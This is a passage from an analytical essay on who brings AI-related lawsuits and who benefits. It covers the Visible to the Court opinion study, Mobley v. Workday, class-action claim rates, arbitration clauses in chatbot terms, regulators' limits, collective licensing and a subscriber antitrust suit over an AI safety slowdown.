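| Companies | 138 (40.4%) | 265 (77.5%) |
| Investors and shareholders | 23 (6.7%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Government bodies | 21 (6.1%) | 24 (7.0%) |
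| Others | 10 (2.9%) | 8 (2.3%) |

Individuals appear as plaintiffs slightly more often than companies, which counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that only the rich get into court. But the two groups bring different claims. Companies rely mostly on intellectual property, which features in 58.7% of the opinions in their cases. Of the opinions in individuals' cases, 45.3% involve consumer protection, 28% data protection, 27.3% intellectual property and 22.7% injury or similar harm, with some in more than one category. About a quarter of these opinions (37) come from class actions, mainly over consumer protection and privacy.

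Most of the companies' intellectual property claims are unlike those against Anthropic or Midjourney. Of the 135 opinions on intellectual property, 57 involve one owner of an AI system suing another, and 39 involve an owner suing a user. One such suit accuses a maker of AI dashboard cameras of opening fake customer accounts to copy a rival's product. Only 29 resemble the authors' and music publishers' suits, in which the people whose work went into a system sue its owner. Generative AI is involved in 44 of the 342 opinions. So the 58.7% mostly reflects businesses suing each other over patents, trade secrets and contracts, and is weak evidence that large copyright owners dominate the making of rules on training.

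### Two sets of percentages, and what opinions leave out

The paper's percentages are inconsistent. Intellectual property accounts for 24.15% of opinions in the text but 28.79% in the main table, because the text divides by 559 and the table by 469. The text counts 217 opinions on AI used in court, while the table's 27.08% corresponds to 127 of 469, so someone may have swapped two digits. The other six topics total 342 opinions either way, which makes 342 the safest base. On that base, discrimination makes up 6.4% of the disputes, compared with the paper's 3.94% and 4.69%.

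Counting opinions also differs from counting lawsuits, because judges write opinions when they have something to decide. A case that settles early may produce none and a long one may produce several, so the opinions overrepresent parties who can afford to keep going. Arbitrators' decisions are mostly private, and GovInfo's collection covers only the federal courts, so it would miss both the ACLU's suit against Clearview, which ended in a state court in Chicago, and the families' coordinated cases against OpenAI in California. The researchers acknowledge that their search also missed opinions that use words such as "algorithm" instead of referring to AI. This could matter a good deal for discrimination cases, since people were complaining about hiring and lending algorithms long before those algorithms were commonly called AI.

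### Harms that appear in the news but not in court

The researchers compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, as it stood on 16 March 2026. Working back from their percentages gives a total of 988 incidents. One person matched the database's categories to the legal topics by comparing their descriptions.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Opinions (share of 342) |
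|---|---|---|
| System failures and safety limitations | 261 (26.4%) | No clear counterpart |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 (19.5%) | Spread over several topics |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 147 (14.9%) | 22 (6.4%) |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 (8.5%) | No clear counterpart |
| Privacy and security | 76 (7.7%) | 43 (12.6%) |
| Intellectual property (nearest match: devaluation of human effort) | 2 (0.2%) | 135 (39.5%) |

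*Visible to the Court* concludes that the outcomes depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms the statutes recognise. The row on disinformation fits this conclusion. If thousands of voters see a fabricated video, each is misled a little, and it is hard to name a law any of them could sue under.

Other rows are less convincing. A patent dispute between two camera makers is not an "incident", so the database would never have recorded it. The row on system failures has no counterpart partly because lawyers classify cases by type of claim. Someone injured by a malfunctioning machine can sue for negligence, usually in a state court, where this study would not find the case. Privacy issues are more common in court than in the database, probably partly because Illinois's biometric law sets fixed damages.

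Discrimination is the most useful row for judging whether a topic produces few cases because people can't afford to sue or because they have no law to sue under. Federal law has prohibited discrimination in hiring for decades, yet discrimination's share of court opinions is less than half its share of incidents.

### Does the stronger party usually win?

A count of plaintiffs doesn't show who won, which is what Galanter's theory is about. Researchers have tested the theory mainly on appeals, where the records are good. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright, Kagan and colleagues, 1987) examined 5,904 cases decided by 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970 and found that the stronger side had a modest average advantage of about five percentage points. By the time a case reaches a state supreme court, many weaker parties have already settled, given up or run out of money.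 The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Haynie (1994) found that litigants with fewer resources did better in the Philippine Supreme Court than the theory predicts.

In *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, their introduction to a collection of papers on Galanter's article, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999) concluded that one could answer the title's question only "impressionistically". Even identifying the winner is difficult, because a party may win something it could have had without suing, or lose but still gain most of what it wanted. Getty, for example, lost most of its case against Stability AI, but by then Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty complained about.

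More recent figures suggest that plaintiffs are doing worse. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) reports that plaintiffs won 70% of the federal civil cases that went to judgment in 1985, and 40% or fewer in recent decades. The median jury award in state courts fell from $72,000 in 1992 to $43,000 in 2005, a drop of about 40% after inflation. Debt collection suits, in which a company that routinely sues is up against a person who rarely does, grew from about one in nine civil cases in 1993 to one in four in 2013.

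These trends are consistent with Galanter's argument but don't prove it. Plaintiffs aren't always the weaker party, since debt collectors are plaintiffs too. The mix of cases has also changed, and Engstrom notes that plaintiffs usually lose some of the types that have become more common, such as prisoners' suits.

The chapter has more direct evidence on settlements. Many American car insurers use a program called Colossus, which converts the details of an injury into a recommended settlement range. Insurers who adopted it reportedly settled injury claims for about 20% less than before. Some allegedly lowered settlements by leaving large awards out of the data, and others by reducing every figure by 10 to 20%. Injured drivers have no comparable record of what other people received.

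Walmart has helped to develop a tool that predicts the outcome and cost of an employment dispute or a customer's fall in a shop. The company can use it to settle with plaintiffs who have strong claims and good lawyers, and fight the rest in court. Engstrom calls the result the "litigation of losers". The car manufacturers Galanter describes shaped precedent in the same way, using judgment and experience, but software makes the choice of cases cheaper and probably more accurate. A low success rate for individuals in published opinions may therefore partly reflect which cases companies chose not to settle.

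### A claim the law recognises but the plaintiff can't afford to prove

In 1995 Judge Richard Posner, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled against an employee who said his employer had fired him because of his race and age. Posner wrote that he could not be confident the employer had not discriminated, but the employee had not presented enough evidence, "perhaps because he could not afford to present more". He reasoned that an hourly worker would rarely win enough to repay the cost of developing the evidence, while an employer has good reason to spend heavily to deter the next claim. Grossman and colleagues quote the passage because Posner cited Galanter in it and then said that judges could do nothing about the imbalance without taking away employers' procedural rights.

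This man lost because he lacked the money to prove his complaint. The law recognised the complaint in full, so his defeat can't be explained by courts accepting some harms and not others.

*Visible to the Court* offers a more doctrinal reason for the shortage of discrimination opinions, noting that plaintiffs must often prove intent to discriminate, which is very hard with an opaque algorithm. Constitutional claims do require that proof, but federal employment law also recognises "disparate impact" claims, which challenge neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group and need no proof of intent. Suppose that software recommends 300 of every 1,000 applicants under 40 and 180 of every 1,000 over 40, and that the difference has nothing to do with the work. An older applicant could challenge the software without showing that anyone wished to exclude older people, but would need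 the figures for both groups, and a rejected applicant sees only their own result.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley has gotten further in court than someone with one rejection letter could expect to get with this kind of claim. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

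Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. It was unclear whether he could, because employment law regulates employers and Workday had not refused to hire him. His lawyers also had to find local counsel in California before continuing, and the judge extended their deadline, according to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed him to try again.

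That July she let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She reasoned that employers had handed part of their traditional role, rejecting applicants, to Workday's software, which could make Workday their agent. She distinguished this from a program that only applies the employer's own criteria, such as a spreadsheet used to sort applicants by age. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics, and that its customers decide whom to reject.

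On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the case as a nationwide collective action over alleged age discrimination. It covers everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin answered in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

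She also held that applicants did not need to show they would have got the job. Having to compete on unequal terms was enough of an injury for them to seek an order stopping the practice, though they might have to show more to claim damages. This reasoning avoids the obstacle that defeated Raw Story's first complaint, and it suits hiring particularly well because most applicants don't get the job. Employers made about 27 million offers through Workday in 2024 on more than 356 million applications, or one for every 13, according to figures the plaintiffs cite in Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

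Unlike the class actions against Anthropic and Clearview, a collective action includes only people who opt in. More than 15,000 did so, but they are a tiny proportion of the people who might qualify.

The plaintiffs have won most of the later legal arguments too. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead, even for people who live and applied outside California, because they allege that Workday runs the screening from its California headquarters. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software can infer an illness from clues such as an employment gap, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast for employers from the law firm Duane Morris. In July Lin refused to let Workday make an early appeal of her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

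Plaintiffs have done much worse at obtaining evidence. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A company that tests its software through its lawyers can apparently learn whether the software discriminates without having to tell the people it may have rejected. Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because under Workday's contracts the data belongs to the employers (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

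In November Workday cited the gap in the evidence when it asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data contains no ages, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

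That last point is serious if the figures hold up, because it suggests that people may be blaming the software for ordinary rejections. The argument about missing ages is weaker. Judge Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation dates could stand in for age, and a party that keeps applicant data out of the case benefits when the other side can't analyse it. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

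The capacity of Mobley's lawyers has also been an issue. In January 2026 a judge remarked that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360. A month later AARP's charitable arm, which represents older Americans' interests, filed a brief supporting the lawyers' reading of age discrimination law. Legal doctrine gave Mobley a claim, but his progress since then has also depended heavily on lawyers, experts and data.

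### The agency that supported Mobley

Federal officials could have taken on much of this work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had already settled with iTutorGroup over software that screened out older applicants, and in April 2024 it filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable. But on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Lin certified the collective 23 days later.

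An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs kept their claim. But the order withdrew public enforcement of the theory that best fits software, because a program that learns from past hiring decisions may disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. People who can't find a lawyer are most likely to feel the loss of the commission's help. Government plaintiffs were already rare in the 342 opinions, and the government cases that *Visible to the Court* describes mostly involve companies that deceived investors or customers about their AI.

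### The cases nobody filed

All of these studies start with cases that somebody brought, so they leave out the people the hypothesis is mainly about, and can even make them look successful. Suppose a developer harms 1,000 people, of whom 100 have large claims and 900 have small ones. Sixty of those with large claims sue and 30 win, a success rate of 50%. Only nine of the other 900 have evidence strong enough to attract a lawyer. Those nine sue, and seven win. Court records would show small claimants winning 78% of the time, even though fewer than 1% of the 900 received anything, compared with 30% of the people with large claims.

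Counting all 893 people who received nothing as victims of injustice could be an error in the other direction, since many people who never sue have no good claim or don't mind what happened. The incident database cannot settle the question because it depends on someone noticing a harm and reporting it, and a job applicant who hears nothing back may not know that software was involved.

A better measure would record what happened to everyone affected, whether or not they went to court. The notice in the Workday case came closer to this than most records do. Before it went out, the court had heard from Mobley and a handful of others. Afterwards, more than 15,000 people signed on to the claim, though nobody yet knows how many of them the software scored.

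## Class actions, regulators and collective bargaining compared

Hardly any of the people who joined the Workday case would have sued alone. A class action, a public regulator, a union or a collecting society can each do the organising that people with small stakes rarely do themselves. But each needs funding, and its funders influence what it asks for.

| Route | What a group needs to start | Who pays | Who chooses the issues | What it can obtain | Who is left out | How it fails |
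|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | A few plaintiffs, a legal claim and a willing law firm | The law firm or an outside funder, for a share of the recovery | Mostly the lawyers | Money, and sometimes a court order | People outside the class definition or under an arbitration clause | The judge refuses to certify, the lawyers settle cheaply, or few members claim |
| Public regulator or attorney general | An official who wants to act | Taxpayers, though some states hire firms for a share | Officials and the politicians above them | Penalties, and orders that protect everyone | People whose complaint is not a priority | Money runs short, the government changes, or the company is out of reach |
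| Union | Workers with a common employer | Members, through dues and lost pay | Elected leaders, subject to a members' vote | Pay and detailed rules for the employer | Freelancers and workers elsewhere | The developer employs none of the members |
| Collecting society | Creators who hand over their rights | Members, through a deduction from royalties | The society's board | Licence fees | Non-members and people without a copyright | Courts decide that developers need no licence |

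### How many class members get paid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collected data on 149 class action settlements from seven companies that administer them. Its *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) reports that in the median case requiring a claim, 9% of the people notified filed one. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, because the largest settlements had the lowest claim rates. About 10% of people who were mailed a packet with a claim form filed a claim, compared with 6% of those sent postcards and 3% of those sent emails. A chatbot company would probably notify its users of a settlement by email.

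At those averages, a settlement notice sent to a million people would bring in 40,000 claims. The administrator would approve about 34,000, and about 26,000 people would cash a cheque. About 100 people would opt out and three would object, so the judge would hear almost nothing from the members whose rights the settlement ends. Even people who open the notice may not understand it. When the FTC showed volunteers sample emails, only 40.5% understood what they had to do to get a refund.

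The study covers large settlements, mostly from 2013 to 2015, in which the administrator could contact at least some members directly. It is therefore little help in judging a case like Clearview's, where nobody had a list of class members. The Anthropic settlement did far better than the average, but it had a list of titles and paid about $3,000 for each. Half the settlements in the FTC's sample paid a typical member less than $69.

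Lawyers on opposite sides interpret these figures differently. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that helped overturn the Clearview settlement, notes that people who are sent a cheque usually cash it, and concludes that settlements should pay members without a claim form wherever possible. An article on the legal site JD Supra argues that low response rates would show that consumers do better in arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides each person's dispute. It cites a study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, that also found a weighted claims rate of 4%.

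The same Bureau study undercuts the article's conclusion. Arbitration may work well for the consumers who use it, but the study found that consumers filed only about 600 arbitrations a year in the markets it examined, while class settlements made some 32 million people a year eligible for relief. If 4% of those people were paid, about 1.3 million people a year would receive money.

### What the lawyers and funders want

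A contingency fee gives a lawyer a reason to win, but not always to hold out for more. Suppose a company offers a class $10 million after its lawyers have worked 2,000 hours. A trial would take another 8,000 hours and offer an even chance of winning $30 million, or $15 million on average. With a 25% fee, the class members would expect $11.25 million from a trial and $7.5 million from the settlement, so they should prefer the trial. Their lawyers would earn $1,250 an hour by settling and an average of $375 an hour by going to trial.

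Judges review class settlements for this reason. But by the time a settlement reaches the judge, the lawyers on both sides want approval, and as few as three class members in a million object.

Outside funding can help with the first problem. A funder pays a case's expenses in return for a share of any winnings, and loses its money if the case fails, so the lawyers can afford to wait for trial. But the funder has its own interests. In Britain, Walter Merricks sued Mastercard for about £14 billion on behalf of about 46 million consumers, and in 2024 agreed to settle for £200 million. His funder, Innsworth, opposed the deal as too low, but a tribunal approved it the following year. Innsworth may have been right about the value of the claim, but it was also protecting its return, and none of the consumers had chosen it as the funder.

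Litigation funders look for large expected payments, so claims with statutory damages suit them. They have little reason to back a case that seeks only to change a chatbot's behaviour.

### Arbitration clauses in chatbot terms

Many Americans give up the right to join a class action when they open an account. Two Supreme Court rulings made this possible on a large scale. One was *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which a couple sued over a $30.22 charge on phones advertised as free. The court held that a federal law favouring arbitration overrode a California rule against contracts that forced such customers to bring their claims individually.

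In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court went further. Merchants showed that the expert evidence for their claim would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, and none of them could recover more than $38,549. The majority held that the class-action waiver still applied, because the law guarantees a right to pursue a claim but not that the claim will be worth the expense. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, summed up the majority's answer as "Too darn bad."

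OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require American users to take disputes to arbitration or small claims court, and they bar class actions. New users have 30 days to opt out through a form. The terms also limit OpenAI's liability, as far as the law allows, to the larger of $100 and what the user paid in the previous year, which is $240 for someone who has paid $20 a month all year. OpenAI can still go to court to stop unauthorised use of its services. Galanter listed writing the contract among the repeat player's advantages, and these clauses are an example.

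SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, waive class actions. They send disputes to courts in two Texas counties, with arbitration only as a fallback. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) send disputes to courts in San Francisco and have no arbitration clause or class waiver, though they cap liability at the larger of $100 and six months' payments. Subscribers who say Anthropic exaggerated how much they could use Claude have therefore been able to bring a proposed class action. A magistrate judge narrowed the case but found the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*.

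Lawyers have countered arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual claims at once, since the company usually pays most of the arbitrators' fees. In 2020 Judge Alsup, who later certified the authors' class against Anthropic, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of its couriers, at a fee of $1,900 each, or about $9.5 million before any hearing. Amazon dropped its own clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 demands over its Alexa devices. It restored one in August 2026, and a spokesperson said arbitration would be fast and cost-effective, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's New User Agreement Seeks to Curb Class-Action Suits* (2026).

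Companies have since written terms to deal with mass arbitration too. When the same lawyers bring 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, OpenAI's terms group them in batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees for each batch. At $1,900 a batch, the amount DoorDash faced for a single courier, 5,010 claims would cost OpenAI about $192,000. Batching may be quicker for users, but it removes most of the pressure that made mass arbitration work.

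Courts don't always enforce such terms. The federal appeals court in California refused to enforce part of an arbitration agreement written by the games company Avia, in a decision reproduced in a *Petition Appendix* (2026) filed with the Supreme Court. Avia's batching rule could have delayed even a decision on whether a player had to arbitrate, and the judges thought the delay might deter players from bringing claims. OpenAI's terms may avoid the same objection because they leave disputes about enforceability to the courts.

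A company must also show that the user agreed to its terms. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* discusses a proposed class action from May 2026 that accuses OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT. California's wiretapping law sets damages of $5,000 per violation, so a class of a million people could claim $5 billion. ChatGPT's homepage says that anyone who sends a message accepts the terms, but a visitor could type a question without noticing that line. The law firm expects OpenAI to face either one enormous class action or a series of confidential arbitrations, depending on whether users agreed to the terms.

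Other plaintiffs have attacked these clauses because of who signed them. Parents suing Character.AI argued that a clause "buried" in its terms could not bind children (MLex, *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue*, 2025). ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that it had forced OpenAI into a cloud computing deal. Microsoft replied that they were dodging OpenAI's arbitration clause (Riley, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*, 2025). The judge refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

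These terms don't affect people who never used the product. An author whose book a developer copied is free to join a class action, while a paying customer of the same developer may not be.

### Regulators' money and politics

Regulators aren't bound by arbitration clauses and don't rely on contingency fees, but they have far less money than the companies they regulate. In 2024 the FTC had a budget of about $426 million and roughly 1,300 staff to police competition and consumer protection in most of the American economy. Anthropic paid more than three times that budget to settle one lawsuit. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is responsible for overseeing Meta's use of Europeans' data, had about €28 million that year, less than Meta's average revenue every two hours.

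Elections can change a regulator's priorities quickly. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases against companies it accused of using AI to deceive people or selling tools for doing so. One was against Rytr, whose software wrote customer reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented, arguing that the FTC was punishing Rytr because some customers might misuse its tool. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025, and in March President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats. In its AI plan that July, the administration told the FTC to review orders that burdened innovation, and in December the commission cancelled the Rytr order.

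Under Ferguson, the FTC continued to bring cases over false claims about what AI products could do, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. The main change was that the new majority was much less willing to act against a toolmaker for its customers' conduct.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave a more general reason to distrust regulators. He argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, because a company with a great deal at stake will lobby harder than millions of consumers who each have a little. This is Olson's argument applied to government. In a 2014 book, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss replied that scholars diagnose such capture too readily, often without showing that industry pressure led an agency to abandon the public interest. The Rytr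 reversal is an example of how hard capture is to show. Industry welcomed the decision, but the two dissenters had explained their view before they had a majority, and an election had changed the government in between.

State attorneys general are less exposed to a change of president. Forty-three states elect them, which gives them a reason to take up popular causes publicly. Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 were due to elect an attorney general on 3 November. The timing doesn't show that the suits lacked merit, and elections are meant to reward officials who protect scattered consumers. But elections also encourage attorneys general to favour harms that voters readily understand, such as danger to children, over bias in a hiring tool, whose victims may not know that the tool rejected them.

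The federal government has also tried to limit what states can do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Supporters reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small developers most, and that one large state could in effect regulate the whole country. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the suits against OpenAI rely mainly on general consumer protection laws, which would be harder to override than a statute about AI.

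### What regulators can do that private lawyers cannot

A regulator can investigate before it accuses anyone. The FTC used that power to obtain the settlement data for its 2019 study, since the administrators had not published it and no class member could have demanded it. It did the same in its inquiry into companion chatbots. Mobley had to survive a motion to dismiss before he could demand evidence from Workday.

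Public officials also don't need an injured client. On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of improperly collecting children's data, one day before the eight states made a similar accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The family's lawyers must persuade a judge to certify a class and may have to defeat an arbitration clause. The states don't have to do either. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a person's arbitration agreement does not bind a public agency that never signed it.

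Regulators have also obtained remedies that private plaintiffs in the AI cases have not. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage app company, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, after the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Both orders protected people who had never complained. Objectors to the Anthropic settlement asked for the deletion of models and were told that this was outside the scope of the case.

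Money is harder for the FTC to obtain because in 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously removed the power the agency had relied on most to win refunds directly in federal court. When the FTC has a list of customers to refund, 67% of recipients cash their cheques, according to the FTC study. When it has to ask people to apply, only 5% to 20% do, so a public agency also struggles to pay people it cannot find.

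### Licences sold by a collecting society

Litigation rarely concerns jobs that AI has replaced. *Visible to the Court* had planned a category for disputes over labour displacement but found too few court opinions to fill it. Unions can bargain over replacement, as the screenwriters did, but only with an employer. Self-employed creators can instead license their work collectively.

A collecting society offers users one licence for its members' whole catalogue at a standard price, so a developer does not have to negotiate with each songwriter. The society deducts its costs and divides the rest according to how much each work is used.

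The Swedish society STIM, which represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, introduced a collective licence for AI in September 2025. Developers that train on its members' songs pay fees in advance and a share of their revenue. They must also use software designed to trace which songs influenced an output, so that STIM can distribute the money accordingly. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that helps people create songs. The licence covers compositions, so it does not pay singers and session musicians for their work on recordings.

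The money is hard to divide because training uses every song at once and nobody can measure precisely what each one contributed. If a society collected $10 million, kept 15% for costs and divided the rest equally among 100,000 members, each would receive $85. Dividing it by popularity would give established songwriters most of the money.

Non-members usually receive nothing. The Nordic countries partly address this with extended collective licensing, which lets a representative society license non-members' works too, unless they opt out. This resembles an American damages class, and in both cases some people may never hear that they can opt out.

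An American developer also has little need for a licence if training is fair use, so a collecting society's bargaining power depends on a copyright owner winning in court. A society can also gain too much power over buyers. Songwriters are competitors, so agreeing on a price is a form of price fixing, and ASCAP has operated under an antitrust settlement with the US government since 1941. If ASCAP and a customer cannot agree on a fee, a court sets it.

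### When scattered people want opposite things

So far, people with small stakes have mostly wanted things that developers did not want to give them. But in September 2026, a group of subscribers sued because AI companies had agreed too readily to a demand from people worried about safety.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down and cooperate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea that day. Six days later four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs wanted to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argued that an agreed slowdown gives customers less for their money. No judge had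 certified a class by 3 October, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026).

The subscribers must first prove an agreement, because antitrust law does not forbid rivals from holding the same opinion or announcing it on the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, though Altman said companies need not wait for one.

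If there was an agreement, the court has little room to consider who might benefit from it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, holding that a defendant cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Millions of people may fear that AI is developing too fast, and many of them probably pay for a chatbot. Those customers would be in the proposed class by default, and the FTC's figures suggest that almost none would opt out.

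Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, also says he is acting for safety. He told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control safety measures. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for rules or for an antitrust exemption. Their position is coherent, since a private agreement gives outsiders no vote and its members can abandon it at will. But President Trump had rejected the companies' calls for regulation, so winning the suit might stop the private slowdown without the government imposing one.

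Less than a month later, the eight states asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could guarantee their safety. OpenAI now faced plaintiffs who said it was going too slowly and others who said it was going too fast, and both groups claimed to represent the public. A court can decide whether either group has a valid claim, but it has no procedure for finding out which one most people agree with.

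The arbitration clauses may also divide the subscribers. OpenAI could try to send ChatGPT users to arbitration, and Musk's company could invoke the class waiver in Grok's terms. Claude's subscribers have agreed to neither, so they would be best placed to sue over the slowdown, which Anthropic proposed.

### Proposals for widening access

One proposal is to put a private right of action into new AI laws, so that people don't depend on an official's priorities. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models largely lacks one and leaves penalties to the attorney general. Such a right can achieve a lot, as it did in Illinois, where the ACLU relied on it in its case against Clearview. But fixed damages can grow far beyond the harm, as the White Castle case shows, and lawyers will look for violations that are easy to prove rather than those that hurt people most. Legislators could reduce both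 problems by allowing individuals to seek court orders but limiting damages, although fewer lawyers would then take the cases.

Fee-shifting makes a losing company pay the winner's lawyers, which would make it practical to sue for a change in conduct when no money is at stake. But in *Buckhannon* (2001), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs generally cannot recover fees under federal law when a company voluntarily changes its behaviour before a judgment. A developer could therefore avoid paying fees by fixing the problem just before losing. Allowing fees in those cases would solve this, but judges would then have to decide why a company changed its product, and companies might hesitate to improve a product during a lawsuit.

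Public money could replace some of the private investment. Ontario's Class Proceedings Fund pays for experts and other expenses, protects plaintiffs from the other side's costs if they lose, and takes 10% of any recovery. A fund like this could support cases that commercial investors would never back. But a committee would choose the cases, and politicians could cut the fund's budget after a suit they disliked. Since 1996, the US Congress has barred legal aid organisations that receive federal grants from bringing class actions.

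A cheaper court would help people whose claims are too different to pool. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Is Supposed to Help Creators* complains that a single copyright case can cost millions of dollars, and points to the Copyright Claims Board, which Congress created for disputes worth up to $30,000. The Board can award limited statutory damages even to owners who registered too late to claim them in federal court, which would help many illustrators. But a developer can refuse to take part, and one facing thousands of illustrators would have good reason to refuse. Congress made participation voluntary partly because the Constitution protects the right to a jury trial.

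Other reforms concern what happens after a settlement. Speakers at an FTC workshop favoured a government website that would list class settlements and reassure people that the notices are genuine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Class Settlement Portal, Other Innovations Could Improve Payouts* (2019). That would help people who already suspect they are owed something, but few others would think to look. Paying members automatically, as Public Citizen recommends, would reach many more. A chatbot company could do this easily for subscribers, whose payment details it already has. To pay people whose photographs or posts ended up in a training set, somebody would first have to identify and locate them, which would mean collecting more personal data about people who are suing over data collection.
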